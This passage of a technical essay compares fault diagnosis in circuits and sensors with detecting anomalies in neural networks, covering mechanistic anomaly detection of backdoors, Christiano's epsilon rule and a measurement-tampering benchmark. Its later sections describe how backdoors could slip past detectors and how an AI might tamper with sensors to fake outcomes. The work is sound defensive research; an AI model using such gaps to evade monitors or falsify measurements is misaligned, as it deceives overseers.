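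A program may also need rules about broken parts just to complete its reasoning. Iwanowski, in *Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, considers a program that applies a rule only when it has actual values for the rule's conditions. For the bulb circuit, this program accepts a third diagnosis, in which only the battery is faulty. That diagnosis contradicts the description, because a working L3 could be lit only if there were voltage, and then L1 and L2 would be lit too. The program doesn't detect the contradiction because it assigns no voltage values once it assumes that the battery is faulty. Iwanowski adds a rule that one terminal of a faulty battery is at ground voltage, which gives the program a value to start from.

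Collins takes the idea of impossibility further. A capacitor could fail in infinitely many ways, for example by behaving like a resistor or like several components at once, but it would still obey conservation of energy. His program therefore uses a general theory of the physical domain to explain failures. In one example, the acid level in a vat is falling although all the valves are closed. The acid must be boiling away or flowing out, and if it isn't leaving through any known pipe, the vat may have a leak. The program needs no fault model for leaks, because a leak is a flow along a path that wasn't in the description.

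The program first finds which assumptions it must drop to remove the contradiction. If it must drop the assumption that the description includes every flow, it searches for a new flow that would explain the falling level. The program therefore needs a complete list of the processes that can change the device instead of a complete list of faults. In a well-understood field, the list of processes is much shorter, but if it omits one, the program may still exclude the correct explanation.

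### A mode that predicts nothing

In 1989, de Kleer and Williams brought fault models back in a program called Sherlock. It assigns each component a *mode*, such as working, stuck at 0 or stuck at 1. Every component also has an unknown mode, which has no rules about how the component behaves, so no reading can contradict it. If a component fails in a way that nobody listed, Sherlock can still identify it as broken.

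If Sherlock treated all modes alike, the unknown mode would make the fault models useless. The absurd diagnosis of the bulb circuit would be possible again, with L3 in its unknown mode. Sherlock therefore assigns each mode a prior probability, with a very small one for the unknown mode.

Its example has three inverters in series, A, B and C. Each works with probability 0.99. A and B usually fail by sticking at 1, and C by sticking at 0, each with probability 0.008. The opposite fault and the unknown mode each have probability 0.001. In the first test the input is 0, and the output is 0 instead of 1. In the second test the input is 1, and the output is 0, as it should be. The probabilities of the main diagnoses are:

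| Diagnosis | After the first test | After the second test |
|---|---|---|
| C stuck at 0 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| B stuck at 1 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| A stuck at 0 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| A, B or C in its unknown mode (each) | 0.027 | 0.014 |

The unknown mode starts with a low probability, which falls further with each test. A reading can be 0 or 1, so when a diagnosis predicts neither value, Sherlock assigns the observed reading a probability of one-half under that diagnosis. The diagnoses with known faults predicted both readings correctly, so their probability rose relative to the others.

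Suppose the second test had given an output of 1 instead. A stuck inverter outputs the same value in both tests, so no single known fault could explain why the final output changed. Nearly all the probability would move to the three diagnoses with a single unknown fault, about a third each. The real cause might be a short from input to output, which isn't on Sherlock's list of faults. Sherlock couldn't identify the short, but its diagnosis would be that one of the inverters had failed in an unlisted way.

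However, with an unknown mode, logic alone can no longer exonerate a component. L3 being lit now shows only that L3 probably works. De Kleer and colleagues show that, with the unknown mode included, adding a component to a diagnosis gives another diagnosis, provided that nothing directly rules out that component being broken. Logically, the unknown mode restores the weak fault model, and the probabilities keep absurd diagnoses at the bottom of the list.

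Struss argued against using either probabilities or an unknown mode. A later program, the Default-based Diagnosis Engine, includes an unknown mode but ranks modes by preference instead of probability. As Struss explains, it considers an unknown fault in a component only if the observations have ruled out all the preferred modes. This avoids estimating the probability of something nobody has seen, but the program's preferences can't show which of two components is more likely to have failed.

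### Eight aircraft accidents

A program that can't identify a fault may still identify the faulty component. Kathy Abbott of NASA tested this idea on aircraft engines in *Robust Operative Diagnosis as Problem Solving in a Hypothesis Space* (1988). Her program, Draphys, works at two levels. The specific level uses rules from pilots and engine designers that link symptoms to known faults. The general level assumes only that some component is abnormal, and traces how the problem would spread to the parts that depend on that component. It keeps every hypothesis that accounts for all the symptoms.

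The test used eight real cases of engine failure from 1970 to 1982. Abbott counted a diagnosis as successful if the correct hypothesis was among those the program kept. The specific rules succeeded in two cases, and the general level succeeded in those two and five more. Four of the eight cases had guided the program's design, so only four were new to it.

In most of the six cases where the specific rules failed, they gave a known but incorrect fault, usually the separation of a turbine blade, instead of no answer. A program that used the general level only when the specific rules found nothing would therefore have missed much of that level's benefit.

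The general level was less precise. In two of its seven successes, the diagnosis listed the fan, the compressor, the combustor and the turbine, which make up most of the engine. But even a vague diagnosis can be useful in flight. A pilot who knows only that something is wrong with the compressor would shut the engine down, though they might reduce the throttle instead if they knew that a blade had eroded.

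All five cases that only the general level solved involved physical damage, such as a fan blade breaking off and hitting a hydraulic line in the wing. The fan and the hydraulic line have no functional connection, so Draphys needs a second model of which parts can damage their neighbors. Without that model, leaving the behavior of broken parts open would not have been enough to solve these cases.

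In the one case that Draphys failed to diagnose, an engine took in a large amount of water during a rainstorm. Draphys attributed the symptoms to the combustor or the turbine because it could not represent an external cause. Struss describes this as a general limitation of component-based diagnosis, which assumes that every malfunction comes from a fault in a known component. A system with a weak fault model can detect the effects of an intruding substance, but will attribute them to whichever components would explain the readings.

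### Detectors trained with and without bad examples

People who monitor neural networks face a similar choice. If they have examples of misbehavior, such as outputs caused by known backdoors, they can train a classifier to distinguish the network's activations in these cases from its activations on normal inputs. This detector resembles a strong fault model. If they have only trusted data, they can build a detector that flags departures from it, which resembles a weak fault model. Mechanistic anomaly detection is of the second kind, because the normal explanation π comes from trusted data alone.

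A classifier learns from bad examples which differences matter. A network's activations vary in many harmless ways, and a detector trained only on trusted data has no direct evidence about which ones indicate misbehavior. It might give the same score to a picture of an unusual breed of dog and a picture containing a backdoor trigger. Like the weak model of the bulbs, it doesn't distinguish a likely fault from an absurd one.

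But a classifier may miss misbehavior that differs from its examples. Suppose all the backdoors in its training set change the output in the network's last few layers, and the classifier learns to detect activity there. A new backdoor that changes how the network recognizes objects in earlier layers might not produce that activity. If the classifier has only two categories, normal and bad, it would label the input normal. Physical negation relies on the same reasoning when it exonerates a component that has none of the listed faults. A short list of faults may be nearly complete for a bulb, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a network can misbehave.

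A detector trained only on trusted data doesn't need such a list, but it can detect only misbehavior that changes something it measures. For instance, a detector that compares each layer's average activation with its usual value will miss a backdoor that leaves those averages unchanged. It may also miss misbehavior that is already present in the trusted data, because it will have learned to treat that misbehavior as normal. Christiano's ε rule allows for a small share of bad cases because of this second problem.

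The other remedies from diagnosis are harder to transfer. Impossibility axioms work for bulbs because there are many things a broken bulb physically can't do. Networks have some similar constraints. For example, in a language model that processes text from left to right, the activations at one word can't depend on later words, so a trigger at the end of a text can't explain unusual activations at the beginning. But these constraints rule out very little, because the same network can compute both its normal outputs and its backdoored ones.

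An unknown mode would let a classifier label behavior as neither normal nor any known kind of misbehavior. The unknown mode works in Sherlock because a reading has only two possible values, so a mode that predicts nothing can give each a probability of one half. Activations are continuous, so a designer would have to choose how wide a range of values the unknown mode covers. With 1,000 activations, doubling the range of each would divide the probability density that the unknown mode gives to any particular set of activations by 2^1000. The classification could then depend more on this arbitrary choice than on the prior probability or the network's behavior.

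A designer could instead run both kinds of detector on every input and treat a flag from either as a reason for caution. The general detector wouldn't identify the misbehavior, but the owner of the vault doesn't need to know how a plan would deceive the cameras to reject it. Like the pilot who shuts down an engine without knowing the exact fault, the owner may respond more drastically than necessary.

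## Ranking diagnoses and choosing the next measurement

After the readings F=10 and G=12, the multiplier-adder circuit has four minimal diagnoses, and a repairer has no logical reason to prefer one of them. The General Diagnostic Engine (GDE) ranks diagnoses by probability and uses the same probabilities to suggest where to measure next. Repeating the ranking and measurement until one diagnosis is clearly the most probable is called *sequential diagnosis*.

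### From failure rates to probabilities

GDE needs one number for each component c, the probability p(c) that it is faulty before anyone has measured anything. The manufacturer may supply this number, or someone may estimate it from past failures. De Kleer and Williams assume that components fail independently, so the prior probability of a diagnosis Δ is a product over all the components:

```
p(Δ) = (product of p(c) for each c in Δ) × (product of 1 − p(c) for each other c)
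```

If each of the circuit's five components fails with probability 0.01, the probability that they all work is 0.99^5, or 0.951. Each single fault has a probability of about 0.0096, and each pair of faults about 0.0001. Single faults are therefore more likely than double ones, a ranking that Reiter's principle of parsimony does not provide.

When someone reads the value v at a point x, GDE updates each probability with Bayes' rule:

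```
p(Δ | x = v) = p(x = v | Δ) × p(Δ) / p(x = v)
```

The factor p(x = v | Δ) is the probability of the reading if Δ is the true diagnosis. It depends on what Δ predicts for x:

- If Δ predicts v, the factor is 1.
- If Δ predicts a different value, the factor is 0.
- If Δ predicts no value, the factor is 1/m, where m is the number of values that x can take.

The last case arises because GDE uses a weak fault model. If A1 is broken, F could be anything, so GDE treats every value of F as equally likely. De Kleer and Williams call this estimate "suspect" but expect it to do little harm, because the diagnoses that predict no value tend to include unnecessary faults and so have low probabilities. In practice, they often use 1 instead of 1/m, which simplifies the calculation and rarely changes the number of measurements needed.

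The system description therefore supplies most of the probabilities. Medical programs that used Bayes' rule had to get theirs from data or experts. De Kleer and Williams cite a calculation that a program with 10 hypotheses and 5 yes-or-no tests would need 2,420 conditional probabilities. GDE needs five failure rates for the circuit.

### The minimum-entropy rule

The ideal way to choose a measurement would be to compare every possible sequence of measurements, but this takes far too much computation. GDE looks only one measurement ahead. It picks the one that should leave the least uncertainty on average, and it measures uncertainty by the *entropy* of the diagnoses' probabilities:

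```
H = −Σ p(Δ) log p(Δ)
```

Entropy is 0 when one diagnosis is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Finding a diagnosis of probability p by repeatedly halving the possibilities takes about log(1/p) steps, so the entropy estimates how many steps remain.

The obvious way to calculate the expected entropy after measuring x would be to go through every possible reading, update every diagnosis, and average the resulting entropies. De Kleer and Williams found a shortcut. Let S_v be the set of diagnoses that predict x = v, and U the set of those that predict no value for x. The probability of reading v is then

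```
p(x = v) = p(S_v) + p(U)/m
```

After that reading, each diagnosis in S_v has probability p(Δ)/p(x = v), and each one in U has 1/m times that. When we put these into the entropy formula, the logarithm of each fraction splits into separate terms. Every diagnosis belongs either to U or to exactly one of the sets S_v, so the terms with log p(Δ) add up to the current entropy, H. The rest simplifies to:

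```
expected entropy = H + Σ p(x = v) log p(x = v) + p(U) log m
```

H is the same whichever point we measure, so the best point is the one with the smallest value of Σ p(x = v) log p(x = v) + p(U) log m. To calculate this, GDE only has to add up the current probabilities of the diagnoses that predict each value, without working out how the probabilities would change after each possible reading.

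The sum over v is smallest when the reading is hardest to predict, so the rule favors measurements whose results are uncertain. Some diagnoses leave the reading random, which adds uncertainty that doesn't help distinguish diagnoses. The term p(U) log m corrects for this.

GDE adds 1 to the formula to get a score, where lower is better. A score of 1 means the measurement would give no information on average. De Kleer and Williams illustrate this with four inverters in a row, each with a failure probability of 0.01. If we know only the input, the best place to measure is the final output, with a score of 0.93, because a fault in any of the inverters could change it. If the output is wrong, the best place is the middle of the row, with a score of 0.31. But if the first inverter is two and a half times as likely to fail as each of the others, it is better to measure just after it.

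### Two faults that cancel

De Kleer and Williams also demonstrate GDE on a difficult fault in the multiplier-adder circuit. M2's output, Y, is 4 instead of 6. A2's output, G, is 2 too high, so it equals 4 + 6 + 2 = 12, the correct value. Each component fails with probability 0.01, and each point can take 16 values.

| Latest reading | Most probable diagnoses | Their probability | Probability of {M2, A2} |
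|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everything works | 0.951 | 0.0001 |
| F=10 | {A1}, {M1}, {M2} | 0.323 each | 0.003 |
| G=12 | {A1}, {M1} | 0.478 each | 0.005 |
| X=6 | {A1} | 0.942 | 0.0095 |
| Y=4 | {M2, A2}, {M2, M3} | 0.488 each | 0.488 |
| Z=6 | {M2, A2} | 0.970 | 0.970 |

At first, F and G have the lowest (best) score, 0.88, because each depends on three components. The reading F=10 leaves three equally likely single faults. Z should be 6 under all three, so measuring it would reveal little. G is now the best choice, with a score of 0.28.

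The reading G=12 eliminates {M2}, because G would be 10 if M2 were the only broken part. To distinguish between A1 and M1, GDE selects X as the next measurement, which should be 6 if A1 is the broken part and 4 if M1 is. X is 6, so the probability of {A1} rises to 0.942. The next six diagnoses, which include the true one, {M2, A2}, are all pairs of faults with a probability of 0.0095 each.

De Kleer and Williams suggest stopping when the probability of a diagnosis approaches a threshold such as 0.9, or a higher one if a mistake would be serious. With a threshold of 0.9, the repairer would stop here and blame A1, even though A1 works. The costs, 0.90 for Y and 0.94 for Z, wouldn't give much reason to continue either.

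If the repairer measures Y anyway, the reading is 4. M2 must be broken, because its inputs are 2 and 3 and it should output 6. A2 or M3 must also be broken, because 4 + 6 is not 12. Measuring Z then gives 6, which makes {M2, A2} by far the most likely diagnosis. Its probability stays at 0.970 because there is nothing left to measure, and under a weak fault model A1, M1 and M3 could each still be broken without affecting the readings.

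The probability of 0.942 was correct. If many circuits had these failure rates and gave the readings F=10, G=12 and X=6, A1 would be broken in about 98% of them, but this circuit is among the other 2%. A repairer who stopped early would probably discover the error soon, because F would still read 10 with a new A1. Stopping early is riskier when nobody can check the result afterward.

A higher threshold wouldn't necessarily help. The probabilities in the table come from the simplified update, which uses 1 instead of 1/m. With the full rule and m = 16, the probability of {A1} after X=6 would be about 0.996, because {A1} predicted the readings at G and X, whereas {M2, A2} allowed G to take any of 16 values and so gave the observed one a probability of only 1/16.

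The result also depends on components failing independently. If a power surge can damage M2 and A2 together, or if someone can choose faults that cancel out, the prior probability of this pair could be much higher than 0.0001. De Kleer and Williams say that GDE could be extended to dependent faults, but that this would require a lot of data.

### Rough estimates and partial lists

Even independent failure rates may be hard to obtain. De Kleer proposed assuming in such cases that every component has a very small probability of failing, as Lang describes in work on default reasoning. If these probabilities are also equal, the diagnoses with the fewest faults are all equally likely, and the others have negligible probability. A program can then count the diagnoses with the fewest faults instead of calculating an entropy. But this assumption makes the mistake in the example worse. After X=6,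 {A1} is the only diagnosis with a single fault, so its probability approaches 1 as the assumed failure rate approaches 0.

Programs also save time by listing only the most probable diagnoses. *Focusing on Probable Diagnoses* (de Kleer, 1991) uses this approach as part of a design that made diagnosis practical for devices with about 3,000 components. GDE can search for diagnoses in order of probability and stop when the probability falls below some fraction of the highest, such as one-tenth. After X is measured as 6, {M2, A2} is only about one-hundredth as likely as {A1}, so GDE would leave it out. {A1} would then be the only diagnosis listed, and there would seem to be nothing left for another measurement to distinguish.

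A list of the most probable diagnoses is a biased sample of all the possible diagnoses. In *Random vs. Best-First*, Rodler (2022) tested whether this bias matters, using eight faulty knowledge bases. Random samples gave better estimates of how many diagnoses a measurement would eliminate. But samples of the most probable diagnoses gave better estimates of how likely each result was, because a few diagnoses often held most of the probability. Diagnosis with these samples also tended to require the fewest measurements when the program used the entropy rule.

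With another rule for choosing measurements, the bias could make many more measurements necessary. In one case, finding the fault took 58 measurements with the most probable diagnoses and 25 with random ones. Every test in Rodler's experiment continued until only one minimal diagnosis remained, so the results show how sampling affects speed but not how often a program would stop too early.

Siddiqi and Huang (2011), in *Sequential Diagnosis by Abstraction*, avoid listing diagnoses at all. Their program compiles the circuit into a logical form that lets it calculate the probability of each wire's value and each gate's failure directly. They compared three ways of choosing measurements on a benchmark circuit with 160 gates, one of which was faulty:

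| Method | Average number of measurements |
|---|---|
| Measure wires in a random order | 92.3 |
| Measure the wire whose value is most uncertain | 42.0 |
| Find the gate most likely to be faulty, then measure its most uncertain wire | 6.7 |

Choosing the most uncertain wire works poorly because a huge number of unlikely diagnoses, many with several faults, make the wires' values seem more uncertain than they are. When Siddiqi and Huang removed all the diagnoses with more than one fault, choosing the most uncertain wire took only 3.7 measurements. A repairer wouldn't normally know how many faults to allow, but can get a similar effect by starting from the most suspicious gate.

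### Changing the inputs

A repairer who can't reach the inside of a device may be able to change its inputs instead. Feldman, Provan and van Gemund (2010), in *A Model-Based Active Testing Approach to Sequential Diagnosis*, call this *active testing*. In their example, a small circuit has four equally likely diagnoses and one input that the repairer controls. Setting this input to 0 for the next test is the better choice because it would leave 1.5 diagnoses on average, compared with 2.125 if it were set to 1.

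Each additional controllable input doubles the number of possible settings. One program therefore changes one input at a time and keeps the change if it reduces the expected number of diagnoses. On a circuit small enough to check every setting, it did nearly as well as an exhaustive search.

But active testing couldn't have found the two faults that cancel. M2's output is always 2 too low and A2's is always 2 too high, so F is always 2 too low and G is always correct. The outputs would be the same if only A1 were broken and its output were always 2 too low. Telling these cases apart requires measuring a point inside the circuit.

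### Probing a circuit and reading activations

Measuring inside a circuit and computing where to measure both take effort. De Kleer and Raiman (1995), in *Trading Off the Costs of Inference vs. Probing in Diagnosis*, present an algorithm that compares the effort of each at every step to select whether to measure or compute. When measurements take a lot of effort, it behaves exactly like GDE. When computation takes a lot of effort, it diagnoses the device with much less total effort than GDE.

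Measuring a neural network takes very little effort, because a program can record every activation as the network runs. If the repairer could have read every value in the circuit this way, they would have seen X=6, Y=4 and Z=6 along with the outputs, and would not have settled on A1. With a neural network, the problem is interpreting the readings rather than choosing where to measure.

The reading Y=4 shows that M2 is broken because, according to the system description, M2 should multiply 2 by 3 and output 6. A network has no such description, so we can't tell whether an activation of 4 is anomalous until a normal explanation, π, specifies what to expect there.

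The minimum-entropy rule also needs diagnoses that predict different values. It selected X because {A1} predicts that X is 6 and {M1} predicts that it is 4. A faulty M1 could output anything, but under {M1} both A1 and M2 work, so X must be 4 for F to be 10. By contrast, the hypothesis that a network's output has some abnormal cause usually predicts no particular activations. The rule would therefore favor activations that π predicts precisely. But if π predicts two activations equally precisely, the rule doesn't distinguish which one a backdoor would be more likely to change.

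Reading every activation also causes false alarms. Suppose a detector reads 10,000 activations and flags an input if any of them falls outside a range that covers 99.9% of its values on trusted data. A normal input would have about 10 activations out of range on average. If the activations varied independently, the detector would flag all but about 1 in 22,000 normal inputs. To flag only 1% of them, it would need ranges so wide that each activation left its range about once in a million inputs. A backdoor that changed many activations slightly could then go unnoticed.

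The detector could instead add up the deviations across a whole layer. This would make many small changes easier to detect, but a large change in one activation could be hidden by the normal variation of the others. Or it could score *features*, patterns of activations that represent properties of the input, such as whether a photograph contains a wheel. This could separate a meaningful change from irrelevant variation, but only if someone has identified the right features.

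Circuit diagnosis involves a similar choice about how finely to divide the device. Siddiqi and Huang's program can treat a group of gates as one component and examine the individual gates only if the group seems faulty. For single faults, this raised the average number of measurements from 6.7 to 15.4 on one circuit but lowered it from 34.1 to 9.3 on another. The program still finds the fault when the groups are poorly chosen, though it may need more measurements, whereas a poor choice of layer or feature in a network could hide the anomaly completely.

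### Failure rates and the limit on bad reasons

To rank possible causes of an anomaly as GDE does, a detector would need something like failure rates for the mechanisms in π. A broken adder stays broken until someone replaces it, but a network's weights are the same for every input, and only the set of mechanisms that produce the output changes. A rate would therefore have to describe how often a mechanism stops producing the behavior in the normal way, rather than how often it breaks.

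Researchers could estimate the prior probability that each mechanism is faulty by counting how often it departs from its usual pattern on trusted data. But if the data is clean, this measures how often harmless inputs look unusual, not how often something is wrong. Researchers could also build backdoors into many test networks and count how often each layer is affected, but those rates would be useful only if real anomalies resembled the test ones. If neither source is good enough, a detector could give every mechanism the same small probability, as de Kleer proposed for components.

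Multiplying the probabilities together would also make a backdoor seem far too unlikely, because it treats abnormalities with a single cause as independent. Suppose a trigger changes 10 features at once, and each feature has a 1% chance of behaving abnormally. If the features were independent, the probability of all 10 doing so would be 10^−20. But if 1 input in 1,000 contains the trigger, the true probability is at least 0.001.

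Christiano's ε is a limit on how much of the behavior in the trusted data can happen for bad reasons. It does not give a prior probability that any particular mechanism is bad or that the next input will be an anomaly.

Ranking by probability and applying the ε rule can lead to different decisions. Suppose the vault's owner thinks each of the three reasons why the diamond appears safe has a 1% chance of being bad, and a new plan relies on the rarest one. Ranking by probability would favor accepting the plan, since its reason is 99% likely to be good. The ε rule would flag the plan anyway, because such a rare reason could be bad without exceeding the limit.

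Evidence also affects the two numbers differently. The readings raised the probability of the pair {M2, A2} from 0.0001 to 0.970. A new input to a network doesn't change ε, which depends on how clean the trusted data is. The owner can set ε without estimating how often each mechanism fails.

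## When the sensors may be wrong

So far, OBS has contained the actual values at F and G. But a repairer sees only meter readings, and meters can break too. Ibargüengoytia, Vadera and Sucar note in *A Layered, Any Time Approach to Sensor Validation* that computer models for control, diagnosis and monitoring usually treat sensor readings as correct. Consistency-based diagnosis can drop this assumption by treating each sensor as another component that can fail.

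### The circuit with two meters

Suppose meter SF measures F and meter SG measures G. SD then needs a rule for meters and two more connections:

```
METER(x) ∧ ¬AB(x) → reading(x) = in(x)
out(A1) = in(SF)
out(A2) = in(SG)
```

OBS now contains reading(SF) = 10 and reading(SG) = 12 instead of the values at F and G. To keep the example small, we assume that the five inputs are still certain.

Both conflicts now include the meters they depend on. The first came from predicting F=12, which contradicts a reading of 10 only if SF works, so it becomes {A1, M1, M2, SF}. The second came from using the value at F to predict G, which relies on both meters, so it becomes {A1, A2, M1, M3, SF, SG}.

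The minimal hitting sets are {A1}, {M1}, {SF}, {M2, M3}, {M2, A2} and {M2, SG}. Four of these are the old diagnoses. In {SF}, the circuit is fine and the meter shows 10 when F is really 12. In {M2, SG}, M2 outputs 4, which lowers both F and G to 10, and SG wrongly shows 12.

Doubting the meters makes the readings less informative. Of the 128 possible sets of components, 119 are now consistent with the readings, compared with 27 of 32 before. A repairer can recover some of the lost information by attaching a second meter, SF2, to F:

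| SF2 reads | Minimal diagnoses |
|---|---|
| 12 | {SF}, {SF2, A1}, {SF2, M1}, {SF2, M2, M3}, {SF2, M2, A2}, {SF2, M2, SG} |
| 10 | {A1}, {M1}, {SF, SF2}, {M2, M3}, {M2, A2}, {M2, SG} |

If SF2 reads 12, the two meters contradict each other, which gives the new conflict {SF, SF2}. A fault in SF is then the only single fault that could explain all the observations. If SF2 reads 10, the meters can explain the observations only if both are faulty, so the remaining single-fault explanations are in the circuit.

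In GDE's example, each component fails with probability 0.01 and each point has 16 possible values. With these numbers, the diagnosis {SF, SF2} is about 1,600 times less likely than {A1}, because it requires a second fault and the second meter must show the same wrong value as the first. This calculation assumes that the meters fail independently.

### Sensor validation in spacecraft and reactors

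Engineers who wrote diagnostic programs for real machines could not treat sensor readings as certain. In *A Fault Detection and Isolation Method Applied to Liquid Oxygen Loading* (1985), Scarl, Jamieson and Delaune worked on the system that loaded liquid oxygen for the Space Shuttle. In *Diagnostic Tolerance for Missing Sensor Data*, Scarl later argued that sensors are at least as likely to fail as other components, and that programs built from if-then rules handle sensor failures poorly.

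Scarl's example is four identical sensors that measure the same quantity. A rule-based program needs one rule to check that all four agree and four more to identify a sensor that disagrees with the rest. Once a sensor has failed, the rules that mention it no longer work, so the programmer has to write versions for every combination of missing sensors, which brings the total to 48 rules. A model-based program needs four short descriptions, each stating that a working sensor shows the true value.

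In Scarl's method, a sensor whose reading differs from the prediction is always a suspect, and the program tests it against the other readings as it would any component. When a reading is missing, the program leaves it out. It may then keep some diagnoses that the reading would have eliminated, but it won't drop a correct one.

Scarl also gives a shortcut. If at most N things are broken and more than N sensors show unexpected values, those sensors can be ruled out as the cause. In the circuit, if only one component can be broken and both SF and SF2 read 10, neither meter is broken. The shortcut requires that no sensor can cause another's unexpected reading. An ammeter can, because its resistance affects the current that other instruments measure, so Scarl models it as two components, a resistor and a sensor that only reports.

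A sensor may be wrong even when its reading looks normal. In *Data Validation During Diagnosis, A Step Beyond Traditional Sensor Validation*, Chandrasekaran and Punch (1987) describe a reactor vessel with a cooling system and a pressure relief system. The temperature is too high, so one of the two systems must have failed. All the cooling sensors look normal, and the sensors on the relief valve indicate a malfunction. But if the relief system had failed, the pressure should be high, and the pressure sensor reads normal. They conclude that the relief system has failed and the pressure sensor is wrong.

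Chandrasekaran and Punch's program works through a hierarchy of possible malfunctions, rating how well the data fit each one and listing any reading that doesn't match what the malfunction should produce. It can accept a malfunction despite such a reading if the other evidence is strong enough. It then tries to resolve the doubtful readings by other means, corrects the data, and repeats the diagnosis until no reading is in doubt or the user is satisfied. They built a version for cooling-system accidents in a boiling-water nuclear power plant, including several scenarios with conflicting data.

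An expert has to specify in advance which readings to question for each malfunction, so the program shares the main weakness of strong fault models. A consistency-based program wouldn't need that list, but it would rule out fewer diagnoses. In the reactor example, it would also keep the diagnosis that the reactor is fine and the temperature sensor and the relief valve's sensors are faulty.

### Readings that agree by design

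Plant designers often install several sensors for each important quantity. Chandrasekaran and Punch point out that one event can disable all of them, especially during a severe malfunction. Using different kinds of sensor, such as thermocouples and mechanical thermometers, makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it.

The independence assumption fails much more seriously when someone wants the readings to be wrong. Suppose A1 has broken, so F is 10, but both meters at F read 12. This can happen by accident only if both meters are broken and both happen to show 12. With the same numbers as before, the probability is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1/16 × 1/16, or about 1 in 2.6 million. Now suppose that in 1 case in 1,000, a saboteur has access to both meters and sets them to 12 to hide the fault. The probability of two false readings that agree is then at least 1 in 1,000. A third meter would make the accident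 another 1,600 times less likely, but it would not stop a saboteur who could reach all three.

A designer could represent the saboteur in SD by adding a component T, which is normal when nobody has tampered with the meters, and making every meter's rule depend on ¬AB(T). Tampering would then count as one fault instead of several. But every conflict relies on at least one meter, so T would belong to every conflict, and {T} would be a minimal diagnosis whenever anything looked wrong. If the saboteur made every reading look normal, there would still be no conflict.

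### Tracing two sensors back to the diamond

In the vault, a thief who tampers with several sensors is in the saboteur's position. Christiano nevertheless hopes that a pressure plate under the diamond can stop the ε rule from flagging a good defense just because it was rare in the trusted data. With a camera and a pressure plate, there are three ways for both to look normal:

- Nobody tries to steal the diamond, so it is safe, and both sensors detect it.
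- A defense stops a thief, so the diamond is safe, and both sensors detect it.
- A thief takes the diamond and tampers with both sensors.

In the first two cases, if we trace the causes back from the sensors, the paths first meet at the fact that the diamond is safe. In the third case, they first meet at the thief. Christiano proposes defining "the diamond is safe" as the place where the paths normally meet.

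To do this, the method uses the sensors' *covariance*, a measure of how much they vary together. Suppose each sensor gives 1 if things look normal and 0 otherwise, the diamond is safe in half of the trusted cases, and both sensors are always right. Each sensor then gives 1 half the time. If they were independent, both would give 1 in a quarter of cases, but both actually give 1 in half of them. The difference, 0.25, is their covariance, and all of it comes from variation in whether the diamond is safe.

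As before, the rule considers every sub-explanation that covers at least 1 − ε of the behavior on trusted data, but the behavior is now that both sensors look normal together. Christiano also requires the sub-explanation to explain separately, on the new input, why the camera looks normal and why the plate looks normal. Of those that qualify, the rule picks the one that explains the least of the agreement between the two sensors.

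Suppose a rare defense has stopped a thief. To explain the camera image, the sub-explanation must include the link from the defense to the diamond being safe. To cover the trusted data, it must also include the link from the diamond being safe to the sensors' covariance. Together, these links explain why the sensors agree, so the input passes.

Suppose a thief has tampered with both sensors. The sub-explanation has to include the links from tampering to the camera and to the plate. But it can leave out the link to the covariance, because tampering accounts for almost none of the covariance in the trusted data. The sub-explanation then explains each reading but not their agreement, so the rule flags the input.

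For this proposal to work, the trusted data must include cases in which the diamond isn't safe, because two sensors that never change have a covariance of 0. The explanation must also have separate parts for each sensor's value and for their covariance. Christiano thought this separation plausible for simple explanations, such as those from cumulant propagation, a more general form of covariance propagation. But the Alignment Research Center mostly set the proposal aside until it knew more about how explanations would work.

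The paths from the diamond to the sensor readings must also share no component. If both readings passed through one recording device, the rule would treat a thief's tampering with that device like a clever defense and let the input pass. Plant designers use different kinds of sensor to avoid the same problem.

The last condition concerns the network. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes it with an imaginary helper who understands only how the network works on trusted data. The helper examines how the network predicted the first sensor's reading, then has to deduce what the network predicts for the second. If the diamond is safe, the helper finds the step where the network represents this and deduces that it predicts a normal reading for the second sensor too. If there has been tampering, the network made the first prediction in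 an unfamiliar way, and the helper can't deduce the second. But this works only if the network represents the diamond's safety once and uses the result for both sensors. It could instead predict each sensor separately, or use entirely different steps for situations unlike the trusted data.

### The measurement-tampering benchmark

Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research built four datasets to test detectors in practice. Each pairs texts with several yes-or-no measurements of some outcome, and a language model learns to predict the measurements from the text.

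| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | Model size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | A diamond is still in a vault | Shine, hardness and printed contents of the vault | 350 million |
| Stories | An AI reaches a profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and transaction records | 1.4 billion |
| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Three properties of an edited version of the text | 7 billion |
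| Function correctness | A program is correct | Its test results | 2 billion |

In the diamond dataset, each text is a short Python program in which a "protector" and a "robber" change a list that initially contains a diamond. In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with a rock of the same hardness, and the protector has rewritten the functions that report the shine and the contents, so all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone. Roger and colleagues call this a *fake positive*, as opposed to a *real positive*, where all the measurements are positive and the diamond is there.

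This dataset has eight versions, each with 5,000 trusted programs, whose measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, 35% have only negative measurements, and 15% have a mixture of positive and negative ones. The detector's training data doesn't show which positives are fake. The detector's score, the AUROC, is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen real positive as more genuine than a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing would give 0.5.

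The most successful technique, *probing for evidence of tampering*, uses failed tampering attempts as training data. If an AI hacks only one of two cameras, for example, the images disagree. Roger and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input, to distinguish trusted cases from untrusted ones with mixed measurements. They then applied it to cases in which every measurement was positive. In diagnosis terms, the probe is trained on cases where the sensors conflict, then used to detect similar activations in cases without a conflict.

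The probe did best on three of the four datasets, but on function correctness it did worse than simple baselines, such as training the model only on trusted cases. In that dataset, mixed results are not strong evidence of tampering, because an honest mistake can also make a program pass some tests and fail others. Roger and colleagues describe several detectors as close to a probe trained on the true answers on the diamonds, but elsewhere they say that none was close.

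A second technique, *exclusion fine-tuning*, is closer to Christiano's idea of a common cause. It trains the model to predict whether all the measurements will be positive, but leaves out the untrusted cases where all of them are. The hope is that the prediction will then depend on the model's representation of the diamond, which the model also uses in the trusted cases, rather than on signs of tampering. The technique scored 0.89 on the diamond dataset but did poorly on the others. A version that used only part of the procedure scored 0.90 on the diamond dataset, so Roger and colleagues doubt that the intended mechanism explains the result.

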